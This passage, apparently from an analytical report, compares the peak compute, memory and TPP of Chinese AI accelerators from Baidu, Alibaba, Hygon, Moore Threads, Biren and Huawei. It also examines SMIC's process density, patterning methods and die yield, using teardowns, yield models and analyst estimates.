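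The third generation, the P800, has a peak of 345 TFLOPS in FP16, according to Baidu. TechInsights took the die out of its package and studied the layout, which confirmed that the chip exists in the form Baidu describes. The layout cannot confirm the peak, because it does not show the clock speed. GMT8 Press' *Baidu’s AI Ace Kunlunxin Prepares For Hong Kong IPO* compares the P800 with Nvidia's H20, which has a peak of 148 TFLOPS, but Nvidia reduced the H20's performance for the Chinese market. The P800's peak is only about 11 percent above that of the A100, Nvidia's flagship of 2020.

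Kunlunxin, Baidu's chip subsidiary, announced two successor chips in November 2025. The M100, for inference, was due in early 2026, and the M300, for training and inference, is due in early 2027, according to Reuters' *Baidu's Kunlunxin valued at close to 23 billion eyes Hong Kong IPO*. Reports of the announcement include no peak compute figure for either chip.

### Alibaba's T-Head

T-Head launched the Zhenwu 810E on January 29, 2026. Caixin Global's *Alibaba’s New Processor Shows Applications Are Key to AI Chip Success* (2026) reports that the launch confirmed earlier speculation about an in-house Alibaba processor, the PPU. TechNode's *Alibaba’s T-Head unveils self-developed AI chip Zhenwu 810E* (2026) lists 96 gigabytes of HBM2e memory. It gives no peak compute figure but cites industry insiders who consider the chip comparable to the H20. Alibaba had installed the chip in clusters of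 10,000 chips before the launch, so the launch date understates the design's age.

T-Head introduced the Zhenwu M890 in May 2026. Wccftech's *Alibaba Targets NVIDIA Hopper With Zhenwu M890 AI Chip* and Peddie's *Alibaba’s T-Head builds China’s Nvidia alternative* both give 0.6 PFLOPS in FP16 and 144 gigabytes of HBM3. TMTPost's *Alibaba's T-Head Unveils Zhenwu M890 AI Chip for Agentic Workloads* (2026) adds that the chip supports formats from FP32 down to FP4 and has three times the performance of the 810E. That puts the 810E at about 200 TFLOPS, somewhat above the H20.

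The M890's 0.6 PFLOPS may not be a dense figure. Wccftech calls it comparable to the A100, whose FP16 peak is 312 TFLOPS dense and 624 sparse. That comparison works only if the M890's figure is also sparse, or if the writer compared a dense figure with a sparse one. If 600 TFLOPS is the sparse peak, the dense peak would be 300 for the M890 and about 100 for the 810E, a third below the H20. This would be hard to reconcile with the insiders' comparison, unless they meant memory, since both chips have 96 gigabytes. A dense figure fits the evidence better and would give the M890 a TPP of at least 9,600, between the Ascend 950's 8,000 and the 910C's 12,800.

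### Hygon and the K100

Hygon calls its accelerators deep computing units (DCUs). Hardware lists give the K100 an FP16 peak of 24.5 TFLOPS and the K100-AI a peak of 192 TFLOPS, almost eight times as high if both figures are taken at face value.

Product names can be ambiguous, as with the K100. The *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an image generator trained on 224 Hygon cards in servers from Sugon, a Chinese computer maker. Its specification table lists the card as the K100 at 196 TFLOPS, which is about the figure other lists give for the K100-AI. The text also mentions "K100 AI accelerators", which could mean AI accelerators called K100 or accelerators called K100 AI. Baidu's first generation also included a K100, which appears in a table of accelerator cards in *A Roadmap for Big Model* (2022).

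The peak formula offers a way out. A test that a user uploaded to Geekbench (2024), a benchmarking site, identifies a K100_AI with 120 compute units, a maximum clock of 1.4 GHz and 64 gigabytes of memory. Hygon has close technical ties to AMD. 方 (2025), in *海光信息（688041）*, a broker's report, traces its server processors to technology that AMD licensed to it, and the DCUs run software in the style of AMD's ROCm. AMD's MI100 accelerator also has 120 compute units. From its published peaks, each unit performs 1,024 FP16 operations per cycle in its matrix circuits and 128 FP32 operations per cycle in its ordinary vector circuits. If Hygon's units work the same way, the peaks are:

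| Clock | Matrix circuits, FP16 | Vector circuits, FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 GHz | 172 TFLOPS | 21.5 TFLOPS |
| 1.5 GHz | 184 TFLOPS | 23.0 TFLOPS |
| 1.6 GHz | 197 TFLOPS | 24.6 TFLOPS |

At 1.6 GHz, the same chip yields both the 196 TFLOPS in the JuZhou report and the 24.5 TFLOPS in the hardware lists, so the lower figure is probably a 32-bit vector peak that someone copied into an FP16 column. Hygon may also have sold a version of the card without working matrix circuits, but the figures can be explained without one. Buyers may also get less than the advertised peak. If the card never runs above the 1.4 GHz shown in Geekbench, its peak is 172 TFLOPS, 10 percent below the lower of the two advertised figures.

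Other entries for the card are no more reliable. The JuZhou report lists the card's memory as HBM3 with a bandwidth of 896 gigabytes per second. GDDR6, the cheaper memory used in graphics cards, delivers that bandwidth over a 512-bit connection at 14 gigabits per second per wire, so the listed memory type is probably wrong. EvoKernel's *海光 DCU K100*, a page in an online hardware catalogue, lists the plain K100 with 192 TFLOPS, 96 gigabytes of memory and 96 compute units. The memory and compute-unit figures contradict the Geekbench readout.

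The full catalogue from EvoKernel (2026) contains a similar error for Biren's BR100. It lists 256 TFLOPS in FP16 and 1,024 TOPS in INT8, and labels both as official, but Biren's own figures are 1,024 and 2,048. Since 256 was the BR100's FP32 peak, the catalogue seems to have put figures for higher-precision formats in the columns for lower-precision ones. It also lists 256 TFLOPS for Cambricon's 590 and 192 for Enflame's T21, but neither figure is very reliable without a second source.

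*Automatic Model-Hardware Co-Adaptation for Heterogeneous AI Accelerators* (2026), a paper on porting language models to different chips, names the BW1000 as Hygon's newer card. In June 2026 Hygon introduced another DCU, which Ubergizmo (2026) describes as a processor for AI training and scientific computing that supports FP64, FP16 and BF16. Hygon's scientific customers need circuits for 64-bit numbers, which take up silicon without adding to the FP16 peak. This may be one reason Hygon's FP16 peaks are modest.

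### Moore Threads, MetaX, Enflame and Iluvatar CoreX

Moore Threads rated its S4000, released in December 2023, at 100 TFLOPS in FP16 and 200 TOPS in INT8, with 48 gigabytes of memory. It advertises up to 1,000 TFLOPS and 80 gigabytes for the S5000. That chip supports FP8, and the 1,000 TFLOPS figure makes sense only as an FP8 peak. If the figure is dense, the chip's TPP would be 8,000, the same as the Ascend 950's, and its FP16 peak would be 500 TFLOPS at the usual two-to-one ratio.

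MetaX lists the C500 at 240 to 280 TFLOPS in FP16, depending on the version, with 64 gigabytes of memory. Li and colleagues checked the C500's main specifications against MetaX's public information and found that they matched, so a wrong datasheet entry does not explain the 31 percent gap between their two ratings of the chip. MetaX presented the C600 in 2025 and has promoted its 144 gigabytes of memory and FP8 support rather than a peak performance figure.

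Enflame published unusually complete details of its first chip. Slides by Enflame (2021) for the Hot Chips conference describe 32 cores, each with 1,024 multiply-accumulate circuits for 16-bit numbers, and a peak of 80 TFLOPS in FP16. The chip therefore performs 65,536 operations per cycle and must run at about 1.22 GHz. The FP32 figures, 256 circuits per core and 20 TFLOPS, imply the same clock speed. The circuits handle 8-bit numbers no faster than 16-bit ones, and the chip's TPP is 1,280. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, made the chip on a 12 nm process.

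Iluvatar CoreX, a Shanghai company that designs general-purpose graphics processors, introduced its Big Island chip in 2021. TechPowerUp reported that TSMC made it at 7 nm with more than 24 billion transistors, and that the company claimed 37 TFLOPS in FP32. The company also claimed peaks of 147 TFLOPS in FP16 and 295 trillion operations per second in INT8.

### Biren and a newcomer

The BR100 came with a smaller version, the BR104. Reuther and colleagues' data table lists the BR104 at 512 TFLOPS in FP16 and 300 watts, half the BR100's peak for slightly more than half its power. Its peak matches that of one of the BR100's two dies.

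Blablová and Rahman (2025) note in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that the BR100 was briefly the fastest chip in the world on paper, but that Biren never made it in large quantities. Biren's sales grew quickly only with later products. Caixin Global's *Cash-Hungry China AI Companies Turn to Hong Kong Listings* (2025) reports that its revenue rose from 500,000 yuan in 2022, the year the BR100 launched, to 337 million yuan in 2024. Biren now sells three chips launched between 2023 and 2025. It doesn't promote any of them as a record-setter like the BR100, and their peak compute figures are much harder to find.

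Zhongcheng Hualong, a lesser-known company, has announced an inference chip called the HL200. A notice on the trading platform Webull lists its peak compute as 0.5 PFLOPS in FP16, 2 in FP8 and 4 in FP4. The FP8 peak is four times the FP16 peak instead of twice, so the chip's TPP is 8,000 in FP16 but 16,000 in FP8 and FP4. Huawei plans a similarly large jump at FP4 in the Ascend 960PR.

The notice also claims an efficiency of 5.12 TFLOPS per watt, but the company has not stated which number format this refers to. The figure implies a power draw of 781 watts if it refers to FP4, 391 watts for FP8 and an implausible 98 watts for FP16.

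### The peaks compared

In the table, "company" marks a figure that the designer published or that reports attribute to the designer. "Estimate" marks an analyst's judgment, and "derived" marks a figure calculated from other published numbers. Peaks are in trillions of operations per second. Where only a 16-bit peak is available, the TPP is a minimum, because the peak in a shorter format could give a higher TPP.

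| Chip | Year | Process | 16-bit peak | Lowest-precision peak | Memory | TPP | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambricon MLU100 | 2018 | TSMC 16 nm | 64–83 | 128–166 (INT8) | – | 1,024–1,331 | company |
| Cambricon MLU290 | 2021 | TSMC 7 nm | 256 (INT16) | 512 (INT8) | 32 GB | 4,096 | company |
| Cambricon MLU370-X8 | 2021 | TSMC 7 nm | 96 | 256 (INT8) | 48 GB | 2,048 | company |
| Cambricon 590 | 2023–2024 | SMIC N+2, disputed | 294–307 | – | – | about 4,700–4,900 | estimate |
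| Baidu Kunlun 1 | 2020 | Samsung 14 nm | 64 | – | – | at least 1,024 | company |
| Baidu Kunlun 2 | 2021 | 7 nm | 128 | – | – | at least 2,048 | company |
| Baidu P800 | by 2025 | – | 345 | – | – | at least 5,520 | company |
| Alibaba 810E | 2026 | – | about 200 | – | 96 GB | about 3,200 | derived |
| Alibaba M890 | 2026 | – | 600 | – | 144 GB | at least 9,600 | company |
| Hygon K100-AI | by 2024 | – | 192–196 | – | 64 GB | at least 3,072 | users and lists |
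| Moore Threads S4000 | 2023 | – | 100 | 200 (INT8) | 48 GB | 1,600 | company |
| Moore Threads S5000 | by 2026 | – | about 500 | 1,000 (FP8) | 80 GB | 8,000 | company; FP16 derived |
| MetaX C500 | 2023 | TSMC 7 nm | 240–280 | – | 64 GB | at least 3,840–4,480 | company |
| Enflame DTU 1.0 | 2019 | GlobalFoundries 12 nm | 80 | 80 (INT8) | two HBM2 stacks | 1,280 | company |
| Iluvatar Big Island | 2021 | TSMC 7 nm | 147 | 295 (INT8) | – | 2,360 | company |
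| Biren BR104 | 2022 | TSMC 7 nm | 512 | – | – | at least 8,192 | company |
| Zhongcheng Hualong HL200 | 2026 | – | 500 | 4,000 (FP4) | – | 16,000 | company |

Only a few steps between generations allow a comparison in the same number of bits:

| Step | Bits | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Cambricon MLU290 to 590 | 16 | 1.15–1.20 times (estimate) |
| Baidu Kunlun 1 to Kunlun 2 | 16 | 2.0 times |
| Baidu Kunlun 2 to P800 | 16 | 2.7 times |
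| Alibaba 810E to M890 | not stated | 3 times (company claim) |
| Moore Threads S4000 to S5000 | 8 | 5 times |

Baidu's growth at each step depends on the disputed figure for Kunlun 2. If the figure is 192 TFLOPS instead of 128, performance grows 3.0 times in the first step and 1.8 times in the second. The growth over both steps is 5.4 times either way.

### What one 7 nm-class die delivers

Large 7 nm-class dies for AI training cluster at roughly 250 to 400 TFLOPS in 16-bit formats. The MLU290, the C500 and the first Ascend 910 are near the bottom of that range, the 590 is in the middle if TrendForce is right, and the best Ascend 910B is at the top. The P800 is also in the range if it has a single compute die. Nvidia's A100, at 312 TFLOPS, is close to the middle. The Chinese chips well below the range are either smaller or cheaper designs, such as the MLU370 and Big Island, or chips that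 also serve scientific computing, such as Hygon's.

Transistor counts help to explain the cluster. The table below lists six chips from TSMC's 7 nm process, and four of them get between 89 and 115 TPP from each billion transistors:

| Chip | Transistors | TPP | TPP per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambricon MLU370 | 39 billion | 2,048 | 53 |
| Cambricon MLU290 | 46 billion | 4,096 | 89 |
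| Nvidia A100 | 54.2 billion | 4,992 | 92 |
| Iluvatar Big Island | 24 billion | 2,360 | 98 |
| AMD MI100 | 25.6 billion | 2,954 | 115 |
| Biren BR100 | 77 billion | 16,384 | 213 |

A foundry's process and the largest practical die size limit the number of transistors on a chip. If designers working within the same limit use a similar share of their transistors for matrix arithmetic, their chips will have similar peak performance, whatever the country or architecture. The design from Iluvatar, a start-up, had about the same peak performance per transistor as Nvidia's, so Chinese designers were not behind on this measure in 2021.

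Two designs are exceptions. Cambricon's MLU370, aimed at a cheaper part of the market, gets about 40 percent less arithmetic from each transistor than the MLU290. Biren's design is far above the rest. The BR104's peak is 64 percent above the A100's, and Biren claims that the BR100 does more than twice as much arithmetic per transistor as the A100. Nvidia's H100, with about 80 billion transistors, has 198 TPP per billion, so a design that devotes enough of the chip to matrix units can reach the level Biren claims. Biren also left out 64-bit arithmetic, which the A100 and H100 both include. But few customers ever had a BR100 to test, whereas years of measurements support the figures for the A100 and H100.

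These exceptions limit what anyone can infer from peak performance alone. Design choices can make two chips from the same process differ by a factor of four in arithmetic per transistor, even if their yield and die size are the same.

The M890's 600 TFLOPS and the S5000's probable 500 are also above the range. T-Head and Moore Threads may have followed Biren's approach to the matrix units or placed two ordinary dies in one package, as Huawei did with the 910C. With two dies, the M890 would need about 300 TFLOPS from each, which is in the middle of the range.

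### Progress after TSMC

TrendForce lists Cambricon, Biren, Moore Threads, MetaX, T-Head and Kunlunxin among the companies that now depend on SMIC's N+2 process for their high-end chips. These companies lost access to foreign foundries at different times.

By the available estimate, Cambricon has stalled, with a gain of 15 to 20 percent between January 2021 and the third quarter of 2024, or 4 to 5 percent a year. TrendForce points out that the 590 did not benefit from a major process improvement, since both N+2 and TSMC's older process are 7 nm-class. Huawei's best die improved at a similar pace over the same years, for the same reason.

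Moore Threads and Alibaba have the largest published gains. The 8-bit peak of Moore Threads' S5000 is five times that of its S4000, even though the United States put the company on the Entity List in October 2023. However, the S4000's FP16 peak was only a third of the A100's, so much of that gain was catching up with what a large 7 nm die could already do. Alibaba's peak tripled, also from a low base of about 200 TFLOPS.

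Baidu has made solid progress, but its progress is poor evidence of how chip designers fare after losing access to TSMC. Samsung made Baidu's first chip, and TrendForce links Kunlunxin to SMIC only in general terms, without saying which foundry makes the P800.

Biren has had the clearest setback. It lost the top of its product range when it lost TSMC as its manufacturer, and it has not advertised a higher peak performance than the BR100's since. It kept selling other chips, and its revenue grew.

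Caixin Global's *Chinese GPU Maker Iluvatar CoreX Seeks $475 Million in Hong Kong Listing* (2025) reports that Iluvatar CoreX's chip packaging services broke down from November 2024 to February 2025, after which the company resumed with another supplier. The disruption began the same month Washington ordered TSMC to stop shipping certain AI chips to Chinese customers. Controls on foundries can thus halt a company's deliveries without changing any chip's peak performance.

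There are no reliable before-and-after figures for MetaX, Enflame, Hygon or Iluvatar. Their silence is weak evidence of slow progress, because a company with a much higher peak would normally advertise it. They may also be silent out of caution, because publishing a high peak draws the attention of American officials.

### Published plans

Outside Huawei, only Alibaba attaches a number to a future chip, and it is a multiple rather than a peak.

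| Company | Chip | Date | What the company has said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Zhenwu V900 | third quarter of 2027 | three times the M890 |
| Alibaba | Zhenwu J900 | third quarter of 2028 | date only |
| Baidu | M100 | 2026 | for large-scale inference |
| Baidu | M300 | 2027 | for training and inference |
| Biren | BR20X | 2026 | date only |
| Biren | later chips | through 2028 | more launches planned |

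Alibaba's dates come from Yicai Global's *Alibaba’s T-Head Launches AI Chip With Triple the Computing Performance*. GMT8 Press reports that Baidu has also promised a new product every year for five years. The table omits Cambricon's 690 because its timing comes from analysts and news reports, not a company roadmap.

Chip designers have commercial reasons to be vague about future performance. Huawei sells complete SuperPoDs and can make up for a weak chip by linking more of them, so it risks little by publishing figures early. A smaller designer that depends on a place in SMIC's production schedule risks promising peak performance it cannot deliver. Several of these companies have also listed their shares or applied to do so, which makes missing a public target more damaging.

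Even Alibaba's multiple is hard to interpret. If it refers to the FP16 peak, the V900 would reach 1.8 PFLOPS and a TPP of 28,800 in 2027. Huawei plans the same TPP a year later for the Ascend 970, not counting that chip's extra FP4 units. Reaching 1.8 PFLOPS would take six of today's 300-TFLOPS dies in one package.

T-Head may be measuring performance differently. The M890 has only 50 percent more memory than the 810E and 14 percent faster links between chips, so the tripling advertised for it must have referred mainly to arithmetic speed. TrendForce, however, describes the tripling as a gain in "overall performance", which could include the effect of switching from FP16 to FP8 or FP4. By that measure, a V900 with the same FP16 peak as the M890 and a faster 4-bit mode could meet the promise.

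## What chip designs reveal about SMIC's process and yield

The peak compute performance of a chip made by SMIC depends on the foundry's transistor density and on its yield, the share of dies that work. SMIC publishes neither, so outsiders measure density in teardowns and estimate yield from arithmetic, leaks and analysts' models.

### Fine patterns without EUV

Engineers describe a row of parallel lines by its pitch, the distance from one line to the next. An immersion DUV scanner can print a pitch of roughly 80 nm in one exposure. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, cut open Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip and measured a pitch of 32.5 nm in its finest wires. SMIC, which has no EUV machines, gets from one figure to the other with a method called self-aligned patterning. In the double version:

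1. The scanner prints temporary lines at a pitch of 80 nm.
2. One machine coats the lines with a thin film, and another etches the film off every flat surface. A strip of film survives on each side of each line.
3. A further etch removes the temporary lines. Two strips now stand where there was one line, so the pitch is 40 nm, and the factory uses the strips as a stencil for the layer below.

Quadruple patterning runs the double-patterning sequence twice, using the strips from the first run as the temporary lines for the second. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC uses it to make the fins, the upright ridges that carry current, in the Kirin 9030's transistors. This reduces the line pitch from 128 nm to 32 nm.

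The thickness of the film sets the spacing, so the factory can double the lines without aligning a second exposure. But every round adds a coating and at least two etches, and each of these steps can leave a defect. The method also produces only long parallel lines, so SMIC needs more masks and exposures to cut them into separate wires, and those cuts must be aligned with the lines. The finest wires in the Kirin 9030 alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm in width, and their trenches narrow towards the bottom more than those of the layers above. TSMC's comparable N6 process has a pitch of about 40 nm in the same layer, for which double patterning is enough.

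SMIC also saved space in its standard cells, the small blocks from which designers assemble logic. It placed a contact directly above the working part of the transistor and left one isolation gap between neighbouring cells instead of two. Each transistor has two fins, down from three or four in the first generations of such transistors. Fewer fins carry less current, which makes a transistor slower at a given voltage. TSMC offers N6 customers a larger three-fin cell for the parts of a chip that must run fast, but Ahmad and Wagner found only the two-fin cell in the Kirin 9030. If SMIC also offers AI chip designers only the two-fin cell, its process limits their chips' clock speed as well as core count.

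### Nodes and labels

SMIC calls its advanced nodes N+1, N+2 and so on. Density is usually measured in millions of transistors per square millimetre, for a standard mix of two common cells. Complete chips have a lower average density because they also contain interfaces and other circuits that pack less tightly.

| Node | Density (million per mm²) | Basis | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | about 93 | derived from cell size | Kirin 9020, most Chinese AI chips |
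| SMIC N+3 | 113 | teardown | Kirin 9030, probably Ascend 950 |
| SMIC N+4 | about 137 | projection | possibly Ascend 970 |
| SMIC N+5 | about 164 | projection | – |
| TSMC N6 | 108 | teardown | MediaTek Helio G99 |
| TSMC N3P | about 224 | Epoch AI | Nvidia Rubin |

Ahmad and Wagner base their density projections almost entirely on cell size. Density rises as the cell's height and the distance between transistor gates (the gate pitch) shrink. N+3 has a cell height of 228 nm and a gate pitch of 57 nm. For N+4, they assume 198 nm and 54 nm, which makes the cell 18 percent smaller and the density 1.22 times as high. They calculate the figure of 93 for N+2 by working backwards from N+3 in the same way, using N+2's cell height of 252 nm and gate pitch of 63 nm and assuming that SMIC's other space-saving measures did not change.

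Photographs of finished chips support that estimate. The rule implies that circuits should shrink by 18 percent from N+2 to N+3. Ahmad and Wagner found that on-chip memory shrank by about 19 percent and a processor core with almost the same design shrank by about 22 percent. They attribute some of the core's reduction to a better layout.

N+4 and N+5 will be harder to reach than N+3 was. At the projected N+4 dimensions, SMIC would probably need quadruple patterning on two more wiring layers. N+5 would require SMIC to move the power supply to the back of the wafer, a new kind of manufacturing for it. Epoch AI expects TSMC's best process to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's throughout.

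Two independent teardowns put SMIC's N+3 process in the 7 nm class, though press reports have called it both 7 nm and 5 nm. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes it as a scaled version of SMIC's 7 nm technology, significantly less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Ahmad and Wagner call it SMIC's third-generation 7 nm process and find it 5 percent denser than N6, which TSMC developed from its own 7 nm node. By their measure, SMIC would not match TSMC's 5 nm density until N+4.

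Node names are confusing because they stopped corresponding to any one dimension long ago, and a single measurement can also mislead. The wires in the Kirin 9030 are spaced at 32.5 nm, closer than the 36 nm in Intel's current laptop chips, although Intel's process is far denser overall. Huawei's own roadmap adds to the confusion. It lists the company's 2025 phone chip at 155 million transistors per square millimetre, 37 percent more than the teardown figure, because Huawei counts differently.

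### Die size and yield

A defect on an essential part of a die ruins it. If defects fall at random across the wafer, the share of dies that escape them all is:

**Y = e^(−D × A)**

Yield can be modeled as Y = e^(−AD), where Y is the yield, A is the area of the die, D is the average number of defects per unit of area, and e is about 2.718. Doubling the area of a die squares its yield, so a process that yields 70 percent at one size yields 49 percent at twice that size.

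Epoch AI applies this yield model to the Kirin 9020, a 137 mm² phone chip, and assumes a yield of 70 percent, which corresponds to 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that density, an 800 mm² die would have 2.08 defects on average, giving a yield of e^(−2.08), or about 12 percent. The next table extends the calculation to the Ascend dies, with wafer counts that allow for incomplete dies around the edge.

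| Die | Area | Yield | Dies per wafer | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 | 137 mm² | 70% (assumed) | 459 | 321 |
| Ascend 950, one of two | about 400 mm² | 35% | 143 | 51 |
| Ascend 910C, one of two | about 665 mm² | 18% | 80 | 14 |
| Near the largest practical size | 800 mm² | 12% | 65 | 8 |

Huawei's decision to shrink the die for the 950 makes sense on these numbers. Working silicon per wafer roughly doubles, from about 9,500 to 20,000 mm². A wafer of 910C dies would supply seven packages with a combined TPP of about 91,000. A wafer of 950 dies would supply 25 packages with a combined TPP of about 202,000, or 2.2 times as much, even though each 950 has 37.5 percent less TPP than a 910C.

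TSMC made many of the 910C's dies, so SMIC's poor yield on large dies limited that chip less than it otherwise would have. Epoch AI says the loss of TSMC's supply is the likely reason for the smaller die. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) recommends that Chinese designers in general use smaller dies and advanced packaging to get reasonable yields.

The comparison assumes the same defect rate for both chips. This probably overstates the 950's yield if SMIC makes it on N+3, because a newer process with more patterning steps usually has more defects. At about 1.8 times the assumed rate, the 950's yield would fall to 16 percent and its advantage per wafer would disappear.

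The table also shows why phones compete so well for SMIC's wafers, since a wafer of phone processors yields more than 20 times as many working chips as a wafer of 910C dies. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) report in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that SMIC devoted a relatively low share of its capacity to Ascend dies because small phone processors made better business sense.

Low yield raises the cost of each working die because the cost of the wafer is spread over fewer of them. At a hypothetical $10,000 per wafer, each working 910C die would cost about $700 at the 18 percent yield and $180 at 70 percent. Morgan Stanley estimated Huawei's 2025 cost at 50,000 yuan for a 910B and 110,000 yuan for a 910C, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. Those estimates appear to include packaging, so they do not show SMIC's wafer price.

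### Selling dies with faulty cores

The formula is too harsh on AI chips in one respect, because a designer can switch off a faulty core and sell the rest. Suppose that each of the 25 cores on a 665 mm² die takes up 10 mm² (an invented size), and keep the defect rate from Epoch AI's example. The other 415 mm² must be free of defects, which is true of 34 percent of dies. Each core has a 97.4 percent chance of working. The share of dies that Huawei could sell then depends on how many cores it insists on:

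| Cores that must work | Saleable dies |
|---|---|
| all 25 | 18% |
| at least 24 | 29% |
| at least 20 | 34% |

Disabling the first core raises yield the most. After a few more, nearly all the remaining losses come from defects outside the cores, where disabling cores doesn't help. Designers can similarly protect a large cache by adding spare rows of memory cells, which would raise all three percentages.

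The 950PR shows signs of the same practice. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* gives the first card built on it a peak of 1.56 PFLOPS in FP4, 78 percent of the 2 PFLOPS on the roadmap. The chip that Shan and Patel tested had 28 active matrix cores. If the card uses the same version, and the full version runs at the same clock speed, the full version has 36 cores, or 18 per die. The peak formula supports this. At 1.7 GHz and twice the FP16 rate of the older cores, 28 cores reach 0.78 PFLOPS in FP8 and 36 reach 1.00.

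Huawei would then be selling a chip with eight of its 36 cores switched off. Poor yield is one possible reason, but some cores may have missed their speed or power targets, or Huawei may have wanted a cheaper model. The number of disabled cores is therefore only a rough guide to the number of defects.

Disabling cores also reduces the benefit of a smaller die. With the same invented core size, 56 percent of 400 mm² dies would have at least 16 of 18 cores working, compared with 34 percent of 665 mm² dies with at least 20 of 25. The smaller die's yield would then be 1.6 times the larger die's, down from twice without disabled cores.

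### Performance per square millimetre

The next table gives each chip's performance density, counting only the area of the compute dies.

| Chip | TPP | Compute dies | TPP per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910 (2019) | 4,096–5,120 | 456 mm² | 9.0–11.2 |
| Ascend 910B, fastest model | 6,400 | 666 mm² | 9.6 |
| Ascend 910C | 12,032–12,800 | about 1,330 mm² | 9.0–9.6 |
| Ascend 950, roadmap | 8,000 | about 800 mm² | 10.0 |
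| Ascend 950PR in the Atlas 350 | 6,240 | about 800 mm² | 7.8 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 814 mm² | 19.4 |

The throughput per square millimetre of Huawei's chips has hardly changed in seven years, because higher clock speeds have almost exactly offset lower core density. Between the slowest 910 and the fastest 910C, the clock speed rose by a factor of 1.85, while the number of cores per 100 mm² fell from 7.0 to 3.8. Part of the fall in core density came from the larger cache and the extra circuits in each core. The process probably contributed too, since Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC made the first 910 on N7+, a version of its 7 nm process that used EUV for a few layers.

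The 950 has a lower TPP than the 910C because it uses less silicon. It has about 60 percent of the 910C's silicon and 62.5 percent of its TPP, so its throughput per square millimetre is about the same. Huawei could still make a chip as powerful as the 910C.

#### Whether the 950 uses N+3

Epoch AI places the 950 on N+3, but in March 2026 TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* judged that N+3 would not be viable for data-centre AI chips, because the process was new and the dies are much larger than those of phone chips. TrendForce considered N+2 more stable and higher-yielding than N+3, and described it as the default process for Chinese AI chips, including Huawei's.

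The core count gives some support to Epoch AI. A chip with 36 cores on 800 mm² has 4.5 cores per 100 mm², 20 percent more than the 910C. That is roughly the gain expected from a move to N+3, which is about 22 percent denser than N+2. The lower clock speed would then explain why throughput per area rose so little. But the core count is inferred and the die area is estimated. If each die measured 440 mm² instead of 400, more than half of the gain in core density would disappear. The 400 mm² dies also partly answer TechInsights' objection, since they are much smaller than the 910C's, though still three times the size of a phone chip. A teardown of the 950 would show which process SMIC used.

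#### Silicon that does not count towards the peak

Some of the 950's area goes to hardware that its peak compute figure doesn't count. Epoch AI notes that Huawei added hardware for SIMT (single instruction, multiple threads), the way of organising parallel work that Nvidia's software relies on. Earlier Ascend chips used a simpler scheme that takes less silicon but is harder to program. Huawei also strengthened the vector units. These additions may make the chip more useful, but they lower its peak compute per square millimetre regardless of SMIC's process.

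Input-output circuits also distort the comparison. The H100 has them on its main die, while the first Ascend 910 has them on a separate 168 mm² die, which TechInsights thinks was made on an older 12 or 16 nm process. Those processes used non-planar transistors, so the legal definition of performance density would include that die and reduce the 910's figure to between 6.6 and 8.2. The 950 also appears to have separate input-output dies. Leaving these dies out is reasonable for judging the main process, but it overstates Huawei's performance density relative to Nvidia's.

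Process explains only part of the difference from the H100. TSMC makes the H100 on a 5 nm-class process that has about 1.2 times the transistor density of N+3. Scaling the 950's figure up by that factor gives about 12, well short of the H100's 19.4. The rest comes from the design, the clock speed and the power supply. Biren's BR100, designed for TSMC's 7 nm process, had 15.3 on paper, so a figure near 10 is typical of Huawei's designs and is not the limit of 7 nm-class manufacturing.

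#### Two foundries behind one specification

A chip's published peak performance can set a lower limit on what its manufacturer achieved, but it doesn't show which factory made the chip. Notebookcheck reports that a teardown found TSMC dies in the 910C, as an earlier one had in the 910B.

Even for dies that SMIC did make, the specification is not enough to identify the process node. CSET says the 910B was made on N+2, while Tom's Hardware says N+1. The chip's peak performance, core count and die area are consistent with either.

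### Estimates of SMIC's yield

Most published yield figures for Ascend chips date from 2025. In February 2025, the Financial Times reported that Huawei had raised the yield of its latest AI chips from 20 percent a year earlier to nearly 40 percent. Wccftech's *Huawei Ascend 910C chip reportedly achieves yield rates equal to NVIDIA H100* attributes the figure to two people familiar with the matter. According to TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025), the improvement made the production line profitable for the first time, and Huawei was aiming for a yield of 60 percent.

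Two banks gave lower yield estimates. Mizuho estimated about 30 percent for the 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). Morgan Stanley estimated 30 percent for the 910B and expected 70 percent by 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* reports that about one in five Cambricon chips meets its specification.

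The table's last column shows the defect rate that would produce each yield on a 665 mm² die if Huawei sold only defect-free dies.

| Source of the estimate | Chip or process | Yield | Defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times, early 2024 | Ascend | 20% | 0.24 |
| Financial Times, February 2025 | Ascend | nearly 40% | 0.14 |
| Mizuho, May 2025 | 910C | about 30% | 0.18 |
| Morgan Stanley, for 2025 | 910B | 30% | 0.18 |
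| Morgan Stanley, for 2027 | 910B | 70% | 0.05 |
| TrendForce, 2025 | N+3 and N+4 | about 20% | die size not given |
| Tom's Hardware | Cambricon | about 20% | die size not given |

The 2025 yield estimates are higher than the 18 percent that follows from Epoch AI's example, but both may be consistent with the same manufacturing quality. Huawei sells dies with disabled cores, and in the invented example above, that practice alone raises the saleable share to between 29 and 34 percent. Nobody has said whether the reported yields count such dies.

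It is also unclear how far the figures describe SMIC. Huawei was using TSMC's dies in the 910C when the Financial Times and Mizuho published their figures. A yield for finished chips could combine dies from both foundries and include packaging losses.

Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2027 would require SMIC to raise yield from 30 to 70 percent. On the same die, SMIC would have to cut its defect rate by a factor of 3.4 in two years, unless Huawei became more willing to sell dies with faulty cores. At the lower defect rate, a phone chip the size of the Kirin 9020 would yield 93 percent.

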